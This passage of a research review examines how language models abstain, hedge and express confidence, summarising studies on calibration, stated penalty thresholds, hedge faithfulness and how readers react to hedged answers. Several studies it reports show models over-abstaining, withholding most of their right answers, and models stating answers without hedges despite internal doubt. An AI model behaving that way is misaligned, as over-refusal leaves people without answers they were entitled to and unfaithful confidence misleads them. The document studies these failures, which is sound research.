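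Yona and colleagues found that published AUROC values, which measure how well a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones, mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85 for realistic factual questions. GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions, and GPT-4o mini reached 0.68 to 0.72 when writing biographies. These are old models, and newer ones may do better. But a model would have to do far better to abstain strictly without withholding many correct answers.

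Good calibration does not prevent this loss. The hypothetical model below also gets 75 of 100 questions right, is perfectly calibrated, and has an AUROC of 0.72.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 40 | 36 | 4 |
| 75% | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| 45% | 20 | 9 | 11 |

Withholding the answers given at 45% confidence removes 11 errors and loses only 9 right answers. Withholding those at 75% removes 10 more errors but loses another 30 right answers. When the model's confidence p is accurate, avoiding each error means losing p/(1 − p) right answers, which is three at 75%. To get down to 4 errors, the model must withhold both groups and lose 39 right answers, the same number as in the simulation. Only better discrimination would reduce this loss, by moving right answers into the 90% group and wrong ones into the 45% group.

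A modest target for reducing errors can be worthwhile because removing the first errors loses the fewest right answers. In *Second Guess*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave four small open models multiple-choice questions twice, the second time with "I don't know" as an extra option. The models rarely chose it, but they often switched to a different answer. Treating every change as an abstention cut errors from 40% of questions to 20%, but also removed right answers to about 9% of questions. This avoided about two errors for each right answer lost, whereas the simulated model lost two right answers for each error avoided.

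### Could models detect more of their errors?

Yona and colleagues suspect that models lack the information to separate their errors from their knowledge much better than they do now. They also discuss the opposing view that models represent the truth internally but researchers have not yet found good ways to read it. If that view is right, a better probe (a classifier trained on a model's internal activity) might improve discrimination. Raising AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85 would cut the loss of right answers in the simulation by almost half.

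*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for this view. It contains over 35,000 questions with no definite answer, drawn from 20 datasets. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without giving the dog's weight. Others are maths problems with facts needed for the solution deleted. Abstaining on such questions loses no right answers, so the main measure was how often a model abstained when it should.

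The 20 models, from 2024 and early 2025, were good at abstaining on questions whose answers nobody knows, but often gave a definite answer when information was missing or the question rested on a false premise. Larger Llama models were no better at abstaining than smaller ones. Training models to reason at length before answering made them more accurate but lowered abstention by 24% on average. The reasoning these models produced often contained doubts that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models have internal signals that a problem cannot be solved, but their answers don't reflect this.

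This shows that models can fail to act on information they have, but not that they have such information about every false belief. A missing weight is visible in the question, whereas a model may store a wrong birthday as firmly as a right one. Yona and colleagues point to earlier findings that truth probes generalize poorly and that models make some errors with high internal confidence. They also cite an experiment in which models learned to confess to deliberate rule-breaking but not to hallucinations. A probe would have to work on obscure facts unlike those it was trained on before it could help models abstain on such facts while withholding fewer correct answers.

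### Whether models follow a stated penalty

Moon's experiments in November 2026 show that telling small open models the penalty for an error does not make them abstain at the appropriate point, although it should be enough for a model that can estimate its chance of being right. Moon gave 1,000 trivia questions to 12 versions of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and stated the confidence threshold in the prompt. At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of a 500-question subset. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%.

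With the "I abstain" line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed how often the models abstained by less than one percentage point. Without it, the higher threshold made them abstain slightly less. Moon also told the models how likely a proposed answer was to be right and asked whether to give it, but their choices still barely depended on the threshold. Eight other open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, also received the "I abstain" line, and the same increase in the threshold changed how often they abstained by at most 5 percentage points.

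The "I abstain" line also made the 12 versions withhold most of their right answers. When Moon told them never to abstain, they got about 47% of the questions right. With the "I abstain" line and a 50% threshold, they attempted 7% of the questions and got about 6% of all the questions right, withholding nearly nine in ten of the right answers they could have given. Moon then applied the threshold outside the models, using each model's assessment of its own answers after correcting those assessments with the help of the answer key. With this method, the models attempted 46% of the questions and got 71% of those right, keeping about two-thirds of the right answers.

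Larger models respond more to the stated threshold, but not enough. According to Moon, the four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% all four still scored worse than a model that always abstains. Models can also abstain too much. In a test by Kumaran and colleagues that Moon cites, GPT-4o declined 47% of questions at a threshold of only 10%.

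Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, directly measured how many right answers are lost when a model abstains. They let a model answer or decline, then made it guess at every question it had declined. In their own prompt, they asked for a confidence score, listed principles such as not making assumptions without evidence, and announced payoffs of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for abstaining. The table compares this prompt with no special instruction and with simply asking the model to say "I don't know" when uncertain. The questions came from PopQA, which includes many obscure facts. The last column shows the share of the model's right answers that a reader would have received, where the total includes right answers the model gave only when forced to guess.

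| Model | Instruction | Answered | Wrong, of those answered | Right answers kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 mini | None | 97.0% | 53.3% | 99.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | "I don't know" | 29.0% | 22.0% | 46.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | I-CALM | 56.4% | 35.5% | 80.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | None | 99.9% | 44.4% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | "I don't know" | 70.4% | 32.5% | 83.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | I-CALM | 70.6% | 32.2% | 87.9% |
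| Llama 3 8B | None | 96.3% | 68.3% | 99.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | "I don't know" | 0.2% | 12.1% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | I-CALM | 44.7% | 51.5% | 80.5% |

The same plain instruction halved the number of right answers GPT-5 mini gave and made Llama abstain almost completely, but Gemini lost barely more right answers with it than with I-CALM. Per 100 questions, GPT-5 mini gave 36 right and 20 wrong answers with I-CALM, and 23 right and 6 wrong with the plain instruction. Which prompt is better depends on how much an error harms the reader. If a right answer gains the reader 1 point and an error loses 1, the reader gains about 16 points with either prompt. If an error loses 3, the reader loses 24 points with I-CALM but gains about 4 with the plain instruction.

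The models also did not strictly follow the payoffs when deciding whether to answer. With +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for abstaining, answering scores better than abstaining only above 70% confidence, yet only 64.5% of GPT-5 mini's answers were right. In a version without the principles, Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for errors from 1 to 100, which raised that threshold to 99.4%. The share of wrong answers hardly changed, from 41.8% to 42.5%. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 lowered the share to 28.5%. But a right answer still scored only 1, so the model should have declined every question, and it still gave 68% of its right answers. The reward for abstaining evidently influences models more than the size of the penalty, but neither precisely controls when they abstain.

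As in Moon's test, a cut-off applied from outside the model sometimes worked better. Zong and colleagues ranked GPT-5 mini's answers by stated confidence and kept the most confident ones, matching the number it gave with I-CALM. Of these, 32.3% were wrong, compared with 35.5% with I-CALM. I-CALM did better for Gemini and Llama.

### Hedged answers and missing answer keys

These tests compare answering with abstaining much more than abstaining with hedging, because most of their graders have no category for a hedged answer. If a reply gives one answer and advises the reader to check it, SimpleQA Verified grades only whether the answer is right. A model that hedged all of its wrong answers and none of its right ones would therefore score the same as a model that gave the same answers without hedging.

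Jackson and colleagues asked for the answer alone, which discourages hedging. Their grading instructions include a reply that admits not knowing who devised a thought experiment but suggests two philosophers, one of them correct. This reply counts as an abstention and earns nothing. AbstentionBench counts expressing uncertainty or adding caveats as abstention. So the same hedged guess could be scored as an error, an abstention or a success, depending on the test.

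Abstention rates can also depend on the grader. When the threshold was stated without an "I abstain" line, Moon's main grader counted about 20% of replies as abstentions, but more than a third of those did not decline in their first sentence. A simpler grader that looked for such a declaration found almost no abstentions by three of the four model families.

All of these tests also rely on an answer key, even if some questions in it are marked as having no answer. Applying their results to uncheckable claims is therefore an extrapolation, and some evidence suggests it is risky. When Moon carried a cut-off over from one set of trivia questions to another, the cut-off scored worse at a 75% threshold than declining every question would have. Drug doses for rare patients and forecasts differ from trivia far more than two sets of trivia questions differ from each other. Nobody can measure a model's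 AUROC on claims whose truth nobody knows, so the loss of right answers there could be smaller or larger than in the simulation.

The stakes also differ when a claim cannot be checked. Someone who gets no answer to a SimpleQA question can look it up in a minute. But a doctor who needs a cefepime dose for a child on a blood filter may find no study to consult. If the model withholds a right answer, the doctor may never find it elsewhere, and a wrong answer is less likely to be caught.

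## Whether a model's hedges match its own confidence

A hedge helps a reader only if the model hedges more on its wrong answers than on its right ones. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) tested this on SimpleQA in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* by converting the wording of each reply into a confidence score. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-5's wording had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Telling GPT-5 to hedge when uncertain raised this only to 0.53, while asking it to state its confidence as a number gave 0.72. Claude Sonnet 4, however, scored 0.82 when told to hedge and 0.49 when asked for a number. Some of that 0.82 may come from abstentions, which Tao and colleagues counted as answers with zero confidence.

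GPT-5's hedges evidently left out information it had about its own reliability. Researchers measure this kind of loss by separately estimating how confident the model is internally and how confident its words sound.

### Estimating internal confidence

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. On a multiple-choice question, a researcher can read the probabilities of A, B, C and D, rescale them to add up to 1 and take the largest as the model's confidence. This works less well for free-form answers, where the average token probability mostly reflects how fluent the text is. Many commercial providers also withhold these probabilities.

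Another way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it the same question many times. If it answers 1961 in 18 of 20 replies and gives other years in the rest, its confidence in 1961 is 90%. This only works if the model picks its words partly at random, because a model that always picks the most likely word will give the same answer each time, however unsure it is. The method works with any chatbot but requires 20 replies instead of one. Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can instead train a probe on it, usually with labelled examples.

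Different estimates of a model's confidence can disagree. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, gave multiple-choice questions in seven languages to 23 versions of open models with up to 32 billion parameters. Token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement among ten answers, then hedges, then percentages stated by the models. The stated percentages clustered at multiples of five and sometimes fell below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing among four options. On open questions, hedges were slightly better calibrated than token probabilities, but both were poor, with average errors of 49 and 54 percentage points respectively.

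Calibration was best in English and significantly worse in every other language except French. A reader using Hindi or Japanese therefore has even less reason to trust a model's confidence.

### Scoring the match between words and confidence

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, introduced the measure that most later work uses. They define a claim's decisiveness as the probability that someone would give it after reading only the reply, and have another language model estimate this. A claim's confidence is the share of repeated answers that do not contradict it. For a reply containing n claims, the faithfulness score is

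1 − (1/n) × Σ |decisiveness − confidence|

Suppose a model replies that Barack Obama is an American politician and adds that it thinks, but isn't sure, that he was born in 1961. The judge rates the decisiveness of the two claims at 1 and 0.5. If the model's repeated answers all agree that he is a politician but half give another birth year, both gaps between decisiveness and confidence are zero and the reply scores 1. If they all give 1961, the hedge was unnecessary, the second gap is 0.5 and the score falls to 0.75. A reply that states 1961 without a hedge when half the repeated answers give another year also scores 0.75. A model that gives the wrong year, 1951, every time and without a hedge still scores 1.

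A simple average of these scores would favour confident models, because a model that never hedges gets a score equal to its average confidence. Yona and colleagues therefore sort replies into ten bands of confidence and average across the bands. A model that never hedges then scores about 0.5, which they use as the baseline for uninformative wording.

That baseline is too low. If a model attached a fifty-fifty hedge to every answer, and its answers covered all ten bands, the average gap would be 0.25 and the score 0.75, yet a reader couldn't use the hedges to decide which answers to trust. A model's score can therefore rise from 0.5 to 0.7 because it hedges more, even if it is no better at choosing which answers to hedge.

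The judge adds its own errors. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, rewrote 300 answers to include hedges that people had already rated. Scores from the 2024 method had a correlation of only 0.21 with the human ratings, compared with 0.67 for their own judge. Tao and colleagues trained a small model on human ratings, and its typical error was about 7 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 17 for GPT-5 using the 2024 instructions. Some disagreement is unavoidable, since Tao and colleagues consider both 30% and 70% reasonable readings of "I believe the answer is apple".

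### What prompting and fine-tuning achieve

The 2024 study tested five GPT and Gemini models, all long superseded. With an ordinary prompt, they never hedged, even when their repeated answers conflicted, and they scored between 0.52 and 0.57. When told to hedge if uncertain, they hedged some answers, but often ones they were sure of. They also declined to answer 10% of questions, up from 1%, and the score excludes those questions.

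Liu and colleagues extended the test to 16 models and ten sets of questions, including maths and science. Without instructions to express doubt, the models' average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. Simple instructions helped a little, and their exact wording hardly mattered. The MetaFaith method uses a strong language model to write a longer instruction, which describes the answering model as highly aware of its own uncertainty and gives examples of hedging phrases. Average scores were up to 0.24 higher with this method than with a simple instruction to hedge.

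Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, trained a model to hedge according to how consistent its answers were. They sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 PopQA questions and measured how much each answer agreed with the others. Another model then added a matching hedge to each answer, such as "possible" for 40–55% agreement or "very likely" for 80–90%. Finally, they trained the original model on its own hedged answers, without needing to know which answers were right.

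The table shows faithfulness scores on PopQA. The three studies used different judges, so small differences between them mean little.

| Study | Model | Ordinary prompt | Told to hedge | Full method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yona and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.53 | 0.58 | – |
| Yona and colleagues, 2024 | Gemini Ultra | 0.54 | 0.70 | – |
| Liu and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-4o mini | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
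| Liu and colleagues, 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.72–0.73 |
| Liu and colleagues, 2025 | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Eikema and colleagues, 2025 | Tülu 3 8B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Eikema and colleagues, 2025 | OLMo 2 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Eikema and colleagues, 2025 | OLMo 2 13B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 |

Only the two fine-tuned OLMo models scored above 0.75, which a model could get by attaching the same hedge to everything. The prompted models may well place their hedges better than that, but we can't tell from these scores. When Liu and colleagues removed the descriptions of self-awareness from the instructions and kept only the examples of hedging phrases, four models still improved by between half and just over three-quarters as much. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from giving the models phrases to use, which is a reason to doubt that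 they place their hedges better.

The evidence for fine-tuning is more direct, because the hedges in the training data were based on how consistently the model itself answered. The improvement carried over to two other sets of questions, where OLMo 2 13B scored 0.76 and 0.77. Its accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points.

The fine-tuned model's hedges can be awkward to read, though. Asked who directed *Two of Us*, the original OLMo 2 13B named Bruce Beresford with an ordinary prompt and John Henderson when told to express uncertainty. The fine-tuned model replied that it was unlikely that Bryan Elsley had directed the film. This accurately reported its low confidence in a guess, but a reader who wanted a name would probably think the model was denying that Elsley was the director.

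Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, had models attach a confidence score to each sentence and rewarded them for faithfulness, meaning that the scores matched the consistency of their answers. Among replies with above-average faithfulness, they gave extra weight to those whose faithfulness the model had predicted accurately. This improved results by up to 63% over standard reinforcement learning. A second model turned the scores into hedges suited to the reader, so a developer could change the wording without repeating the training. The method also rewarded correctness, so it needs known answers to its training questions, unlike that of Eikema and colleagues.

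Of the two studies led by Liu, the 2025 one reports that MetaFaith prompting largely preserved accuracy, but the 2026 one describes such prompting as lowering it.

### Whether hedges keep their meaning

A model's hedges could be useful even if they didn't have their usual meanings. If a model said "perhaps" only when it was 90% sure, a reader who knew this could interpret the word correctly. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) looked for such model-specific meanings in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. For each phrase, they averaged the model's confidence in the sentences that contained it, then used that average to predict the model's confidence in other sentences with the same phrase.

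On new questions from the same set, the predictions were off by 8 to 16 percentage points. On a different set they were off by 12 to 29 points, and GPT-5's error rose from 11 to 26. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest error across sets, but its phrases all stood for nearly the same level of confidence. This makes them easy to predict and of little use for telling answers apart.

The order of the phrases, from least to most confident, looked more stable largely because Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as one of the phrases. For Qwen3-32B, the rankings from different sets had an average correlation of 0.88 with it included and 0.27 without it. Most of the other models also showed a marked drop. The main thing that carries over from one subject to another is whether the model hedged at all. Someone who learned what "probably" means in a chatbot's history answers could not safely apply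 that to its medical answers.

Finding the right words for a known probability is an easier task, and the best model tested does it well. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models simulated forecasts of events such as floods and cancer. Each forecast was a set of 100 estimates of the same probability. The models had to choose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, and another for how certain the forecast was. A score of 1 meant that the phrases rose in step with the numbers and the model used every phrase.

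GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood, and its phrases were on average within 8 percentage points of the values that experts attach to them. For certainty it scored only 0.37, or 0.57 on an alternative measure based on the spread of the estimates. Like the other models, it nearly always used moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain". Supplying the summary figures directly did not help.

So GPT-5.4 can put a supplied probability into words. If newer models still hedge their own answers badly, this is more likely because they can't access their own confidence or don't mention it. GPT-5.4's low score for certainty matters for forecasts, where a reader needs to distinguish a 30% estimate based on decades of records from one based on almost nothing.

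### How a model comes to answer or abstain

Studies of models' internal workings suggest that models sometimes answer despite an internal signal to abstain. Researchers at Anthropic found that a familiar name can switch off a model's default "can't answer" response. This is useful when the model knows the answer, but it may recognise a name without knowing the particular fact. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, cite earlier work that traced some hallucinations to misfires in the parts of a model that recognise names.

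Nguyen and colleagues studied ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They mixed answerable questions with questions that had no definite answer and questions about passages that left out a needed fact. Just before a model produced its first token, they compared the most likely token that would begin an answer with the most likely token that would begin an abstention, such as "I don't know". The more likely of the two correctly indicated whether the model would answer or abstain 97.6% of the time.

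The difference between the two separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.81, but the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable ones. To find out why, Nguyen and colleagues identified the parts of each model that affected the choice, typically about 5% of those they examined. The parts that promoted answering mostly acted in earlier layers, and those that promoted abstaining acted later, often too weakly to reverse the decision. Strengthening the answering parts tenfold almost eliminated unnecessary abstentions, but strengthening the abstaining parts a thousandfold still left the models answering many questions they should have declined.

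A small classifier that used the activity of these parts chose correctly 81% of the time, 12 percentage points more often than the models' own first-token preference. It cut unnecessary abstentions from 32% to 13% and improved decisions on two sets of questions it had not been trained on. So the models contained usable information that their replies did not reflect.

Nguyen and colleagues did not study wrong answers to answerable questions, so their result, like AbstentionBench's, provides little evidence about whether a model can detect a false belief.

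### Aiming for faithfulness when nobody has the answer

Yona and colleagues (2026) propose that developers make faithful uncertainty a separate goal while continuing to teach models more facts. "I am confident" would mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am uncertain" would mean that it might well give a conflicting one. Hedging would keep the correct answers that the model in their simulation withheld by abstaining.

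They argue that this goal is achievable because everything it requires is inside the model. Someone can check whether a model conveyed its 60% confidence just by comparing its words with its repeated answers, and needs to check those answers against the world only to learn whether the confidence is justified.

The match between a model's hedges and its own confidence matters most for uncheckable claims, because measuring calibration and discrimination requires an answer key. Hambrick and colleagues found that a chatbot could give very different doses when asked the same question again. A chatbot that does this and states each dose without a hedge is unfaithful, and a hospital could discover this without knowing the right dose. The hospital could also run this test on the kind of case its doctors face, instead of relying on results from trivia questions.

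Agreement across repeated replies can overstate a model's confidence in a forecast. A model that thinks a candidate has a 60% chance of winning might name that candidate in all 20 replies. A tester would have to ask for probabilities instead and see how much they vary. Stable probabilities would show that the model's forecast was settled, but it could still be inaccurate.

The proposal's main weakness is that a model can be consistently and confidently wrong. Suppose a perfectly faithful model answers 100 questions. On 70 it gives the same answer every time, and 60 of those answers are right. On the other 30 its answers vary, so it hedges, and 15 are right. Hedges accompany 15 of the 25 errors. The other 10 come without a hedge, and a reader who has learned to trust the model's hedges will be more inclined to believe those wrong answers.

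With an answer key, a tester could count those 10 errors and tell readers that unhedged answers are right 86% of the time. Without one, nobody would know whether the figure was 86% or 50%, and the model's faithfulness score would be perfect in both cases. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and accept that only better knowledge can remove them. Training on human preferences can add more of them, since it tends to make a model's answers more uniform without making them more accurate. A faithful hedge is therefore a good reason to doubt an uncheckable claim, but readers have much less reason to believe a claim just because it has no hedge.

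Yona and colleagues also warn that models may learn to imitate hedging without expressing their actual uncertainty. A model could, for example, learn to hedge whenever a question mentions an obscure person. This would help readers somewhat, because models make more mistakes about obscure people. But the hedging would be wrong when the model knew the obscure fact or was unsure about a famous person. One way to check for this is to compare a model's hedges with both its own consistency and another model's. If the hedges match both equally well, they probably reflect how hard the question looks.

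Training examples can teach a model to express doubt it doesn't have. A fixed set of model replies will include "I'm not sure" for facts that the model being trained knows well. Eikema and colleagues avoided this by basing the hedges on the same model's answers. But those hedges reflect the model's confidence before the training, and they go out of date when a developer teaches it new facts or changes how consistently it answers. The developer would then have to sample its answers again and repeat the fine-tuning.

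## How readers respond to hedged answers

Hedging is better than abstaining only if enough readers notice the hedge and act on it. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested this on 404 American crowdworkers in *I'm Not Sure, But*. Each participant answered eight yes-or-no medical questions whose answers few laypeople would know. One of the four groups saw no AI replies. The other three saw replies from a fictional AI search engine, adapted from Microsoft's Copilot, and half of those replies were wrong. One of these three groups saw no hedges. For the other two, half the replies opened with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). Everyone could use the internet and received a flat $5.

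| Group | People | Gave the AI's answer | Answered correctly | Minutes per question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI without hedges | 104 | 80.9% | 63.9% | 2.13 |
| AI with first-person hedges | 92 | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.10 |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 94 | 77.6% | 67.9% | 2.03 |
| No AI | 114 | 58.4% | 74.2% | 1.57 |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the AI and raised accuracy. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same directions, but these could have been due to chance. First-person hedges also made people less keen to use the system (2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 without hedges).

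Kim and colleagues then separately analyzed over-reliance (accepting a wrong answer) and under-reliance (rejecting a right one). This analysis was exploratory, so its figures are less certain than those above.

| Group | Reply | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI without hedges | Unhedged | 67.0% | 11.5% |
| First-person hedges | Unhedged | 56.4% | 7.8% |
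| First-person hedges | Hedged | 48.0% | 10.8% |
| Impersonal hedges | Unhedged | 67.2% | 5.2% |
| Impersonal hedges | Hedged | 52.0% | 16.9% |

Readers still accepted about half of the wrong answers that carried a hedge, while people without the AI arrived at the same wrong answers only 35% of the time. First-person hedges also seem to have made readers warier in general, since readers who saw them accepted fewer of the unhedged wrong answers than people who never saw a hedge.

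Both first-person and impersonal hedges prevented more over-reliance than they added under-reliance, but the system tested was wrong half the time. If readers reacted the same way to a more accurate system, first-person hedges would prevent about 8 mistakes per 100 wrong answers and cause about 3 per 100 right ones. They would therefore raise readers' accuracy only if more than about 26% of the hedged answers were wrong. For impersonal hedges, the threshold is about 43%.

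Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedge didn't indicate whether an answer was right. Someone who knew nothing about the question and couldn't look it up would have been right half the time on average, however they responded to the hedges. The improvement must therefore have come from what people already knew or looked up. People in the first-person group reported searching the internet for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. This benefit would largely disappear for a claim that readers cannot check.

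The group without the AI scored highest and spent about half a minute less on each question than people who saw unhedged replies. Getting no answer from the AI was at least as good as getting a hedged one when the questions were searchable and the system was this unreliable.

### What readers infer from the wording

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked 301 people to read a model's explanation and estimate how likely its answer was to be right. The questions were trivia or difficult multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o had answered between 50% and 63% of them correctly. Most participants lacked the expertise to judge the answers themselves.

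People who read the models' ordinary explanations overestimated how often the models were right. The models' internal confidence, measured from token probabilities, separated right answers from wrong ones better than the readers' estimates did. The explanations therefore left out information about reliability that the token probabilities contained.

In a second experiment, with 179 of the participants, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and how confident they sounded. Longer explanations made readers more confident even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, readers' confidence was better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. A developer who adds hedges may therefore also need to shorten the explanations, or their length could offset part of the effect.

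The same hedge can have a different effect in another language. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) recruited 45 bilingual people for each pairing of English with French, German or Japanese. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in the other language. Participants read only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...", then chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer.

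People relied on confidently worded replies 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. Reliance on hedged replies in French and German did not differ significantly from English, but the Japanese speakers relied on them more in Japanese than in English. One likely reason is that Japanese speakers hedge routinely, so readers take a phrase like "I think" as ordinary speech rather than a warning. When Rathi and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to express its confidence, 59% of the phrases it used in Japanese were weak, but those extra hedges did not offset readers' tendency to discount them.

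To estimate how often a reader would rely on a wrong but confidently worded answer, Rathi and colleagues multiplied the rate at which people relied on confident wording by the rate at which such answers were wrong. The result was 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese for GPT-4o, and 25% and 55% for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. These models are old and newer ones may make fewer such errors, but the differences between readers could persist. The task probably exaggerated the effect of the wording, because people had nothing else to judge.

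Numbers avoid some of these problems, but readers disagree about what a confidence score measures. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight American chatbot users aged 16 to 29. Some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One participant assumed that high confidence meant the AI had already checked the answer, so they didn't need to. Several people switched between interpretations during the interview. Even a perfectly calibrated score of 85% could therefore discourage readers from checking an answer if they think the score means it has already been verified.

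### Labels, percentages and highlighted words

Warren and colleagues also ran an experiment with 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Each person saw a screenshot of one chatbot exchange about caring for a snake plant, calculating an acceleration or the dose of the blood-pressure drug labetalol. The answer was right or wrong, and it came with a confidence indicator, source icons, both or neither. The indicator showed high or low confidence regardless of whether the answer was right. It was a label, a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), or a sentence about whether sources agreed, shown with source icons.

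High-confidence indicators raised the perceived accuracy of an answer from 3.62 to 3.77 on a five-point scale. Readers also rated right answers higher than wrong ones by about the same amount (3.77 compared with 3.62). Both effects were tiny. Percentages did not clearly produce a larger gap between high and low confidence than other indicators did, even though a reader who took 85% and 30% literally should have rated those answers very differently. The response may have been weak partly because participants had no decision to make.

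The differences between types of indicator were also small. Before participants learned whether the answer was right, they trusted the chatbot most with confidence labels, less with source icons alone, and least with percentages. The perceived accuracy of the answers did not differ significantly between any two types. After Warren and colleagues revealed whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer significantly affected trust or overall impressions of the chatbot. The answer's correctness now had a very large effect on trust, of almost two standard deviations.

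These effects disappeared after a correction, but readers get no such correction when a claim cannot be checked. They may have to act on their first impression, which the indicator did affect.

Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell by 0.57 points after a high-confidence indicator and by 0.41 after a low-confidence one. Warren and colleagues infer that developers should err towards caution, because people react harshly to confident mistakes. But readers who saw high-confidence indicators may also have started with more trust to lose.

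Participants rated medical answers as less accurate than answers on other topics. Warren and colleagues suggest that confidence indicators also had weaker effects on medical topics, but they found no significant interaction between topic and confidence level when they analysed perceived accuracy. There is therefore stronger evidence that readers are generally sceptical of medical answers than that they ignore confidence indicators on them.

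A long answer can contain both well-established facts and guesses, so one uncertainty score for the whole answer may be too coarse. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared three ways of marking uncertainty, using 192 people in four groups of 48. The task closely followed that of Kim and colleagues, with eight yes-or-no medical questions, four of which the AI got wrong. One group saw a single uncertainty score for each answer. Another saw a diagram with a score for the main claim and for each argument for or against it. A third saw uncertain words highlighted in red, and the fourth saw no uncertainty information.

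Highlighting words increased agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. The other displays did not significantly change agreement, but they made people less confident in their own final answers. The diagram also discouraged checking. People who saw it clicked a source link on 32% of questions and searched the web on 25%. The group without uncertainty information clicked a link on 56% and searched on 34%. One participant did not check because the AI seemed to have summarised all the key information.

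None of the displays significantly improved accuracy, which was between 62% and 66% in every group. Villavicencio and colleagues note that the model's uncertainty scores were often too low when its answers were wrong, so the displays may have reassured people about wrong answers. The experiment also did not isolate the effect of finer marking, because each display looked different and the highlighting used token probabilities, while the other scores came from asking the model how confident it was. Token probabilities partly reflect the choice of words, so a highlighted word is not necessarily a doubtful fact.

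Readers may need help acting on a hedge as well as locating it. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary confidence cues with a tool that picks out doubtful passages, ranks them, explains the concern and suggests what to do. In a small test with 18 people who had limited time or effort for checking, the tool made checking more efficient and made it feel like less work. The tool helps most when the answer contains something the reader can check.

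### Ideal hedges and real ones

The studies above do not show how much a hedge would help if it appeared only on wrong answers. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley tested this in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), using a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI chooses and places it. The person sees the target pattern but not the AI's available pieces, so a description like "the pink spiral" may fit several of them.

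In the experiment, 210 people in the United Kingdom read recorded exchanges from the person's side. They judged whether the AI had chosen the intended piece, then said whether they would accept the move, undo it, ask for an explanation or give a clearer instruction. Only about 36% of the moves were right. Each participant saw one of five versions of the exchanges:

- the AI's original messages, which were often vague
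- those messages with a precise description of the chosen piece
- the descriptions with ideal hedges, which the researchers added to about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones
- the descriptions with the same hedges on moves where the model's own uncertainty was high
- the original messages with the AI's board visible

The last column of the table shows the number of right moves a reader would accept minus the number of wrong ones, per 100 moves, so an AI that never moved would score zero.

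| Version | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | Right minus wrong, per 100 moves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | −21 |
| Description | 78.6% | 57.1% | −8 |
| Description, ideal hedges | 73.7% | 36.4% | +4 |
| Description, model's own hedges | 60.1% | 50.2% | −10 |
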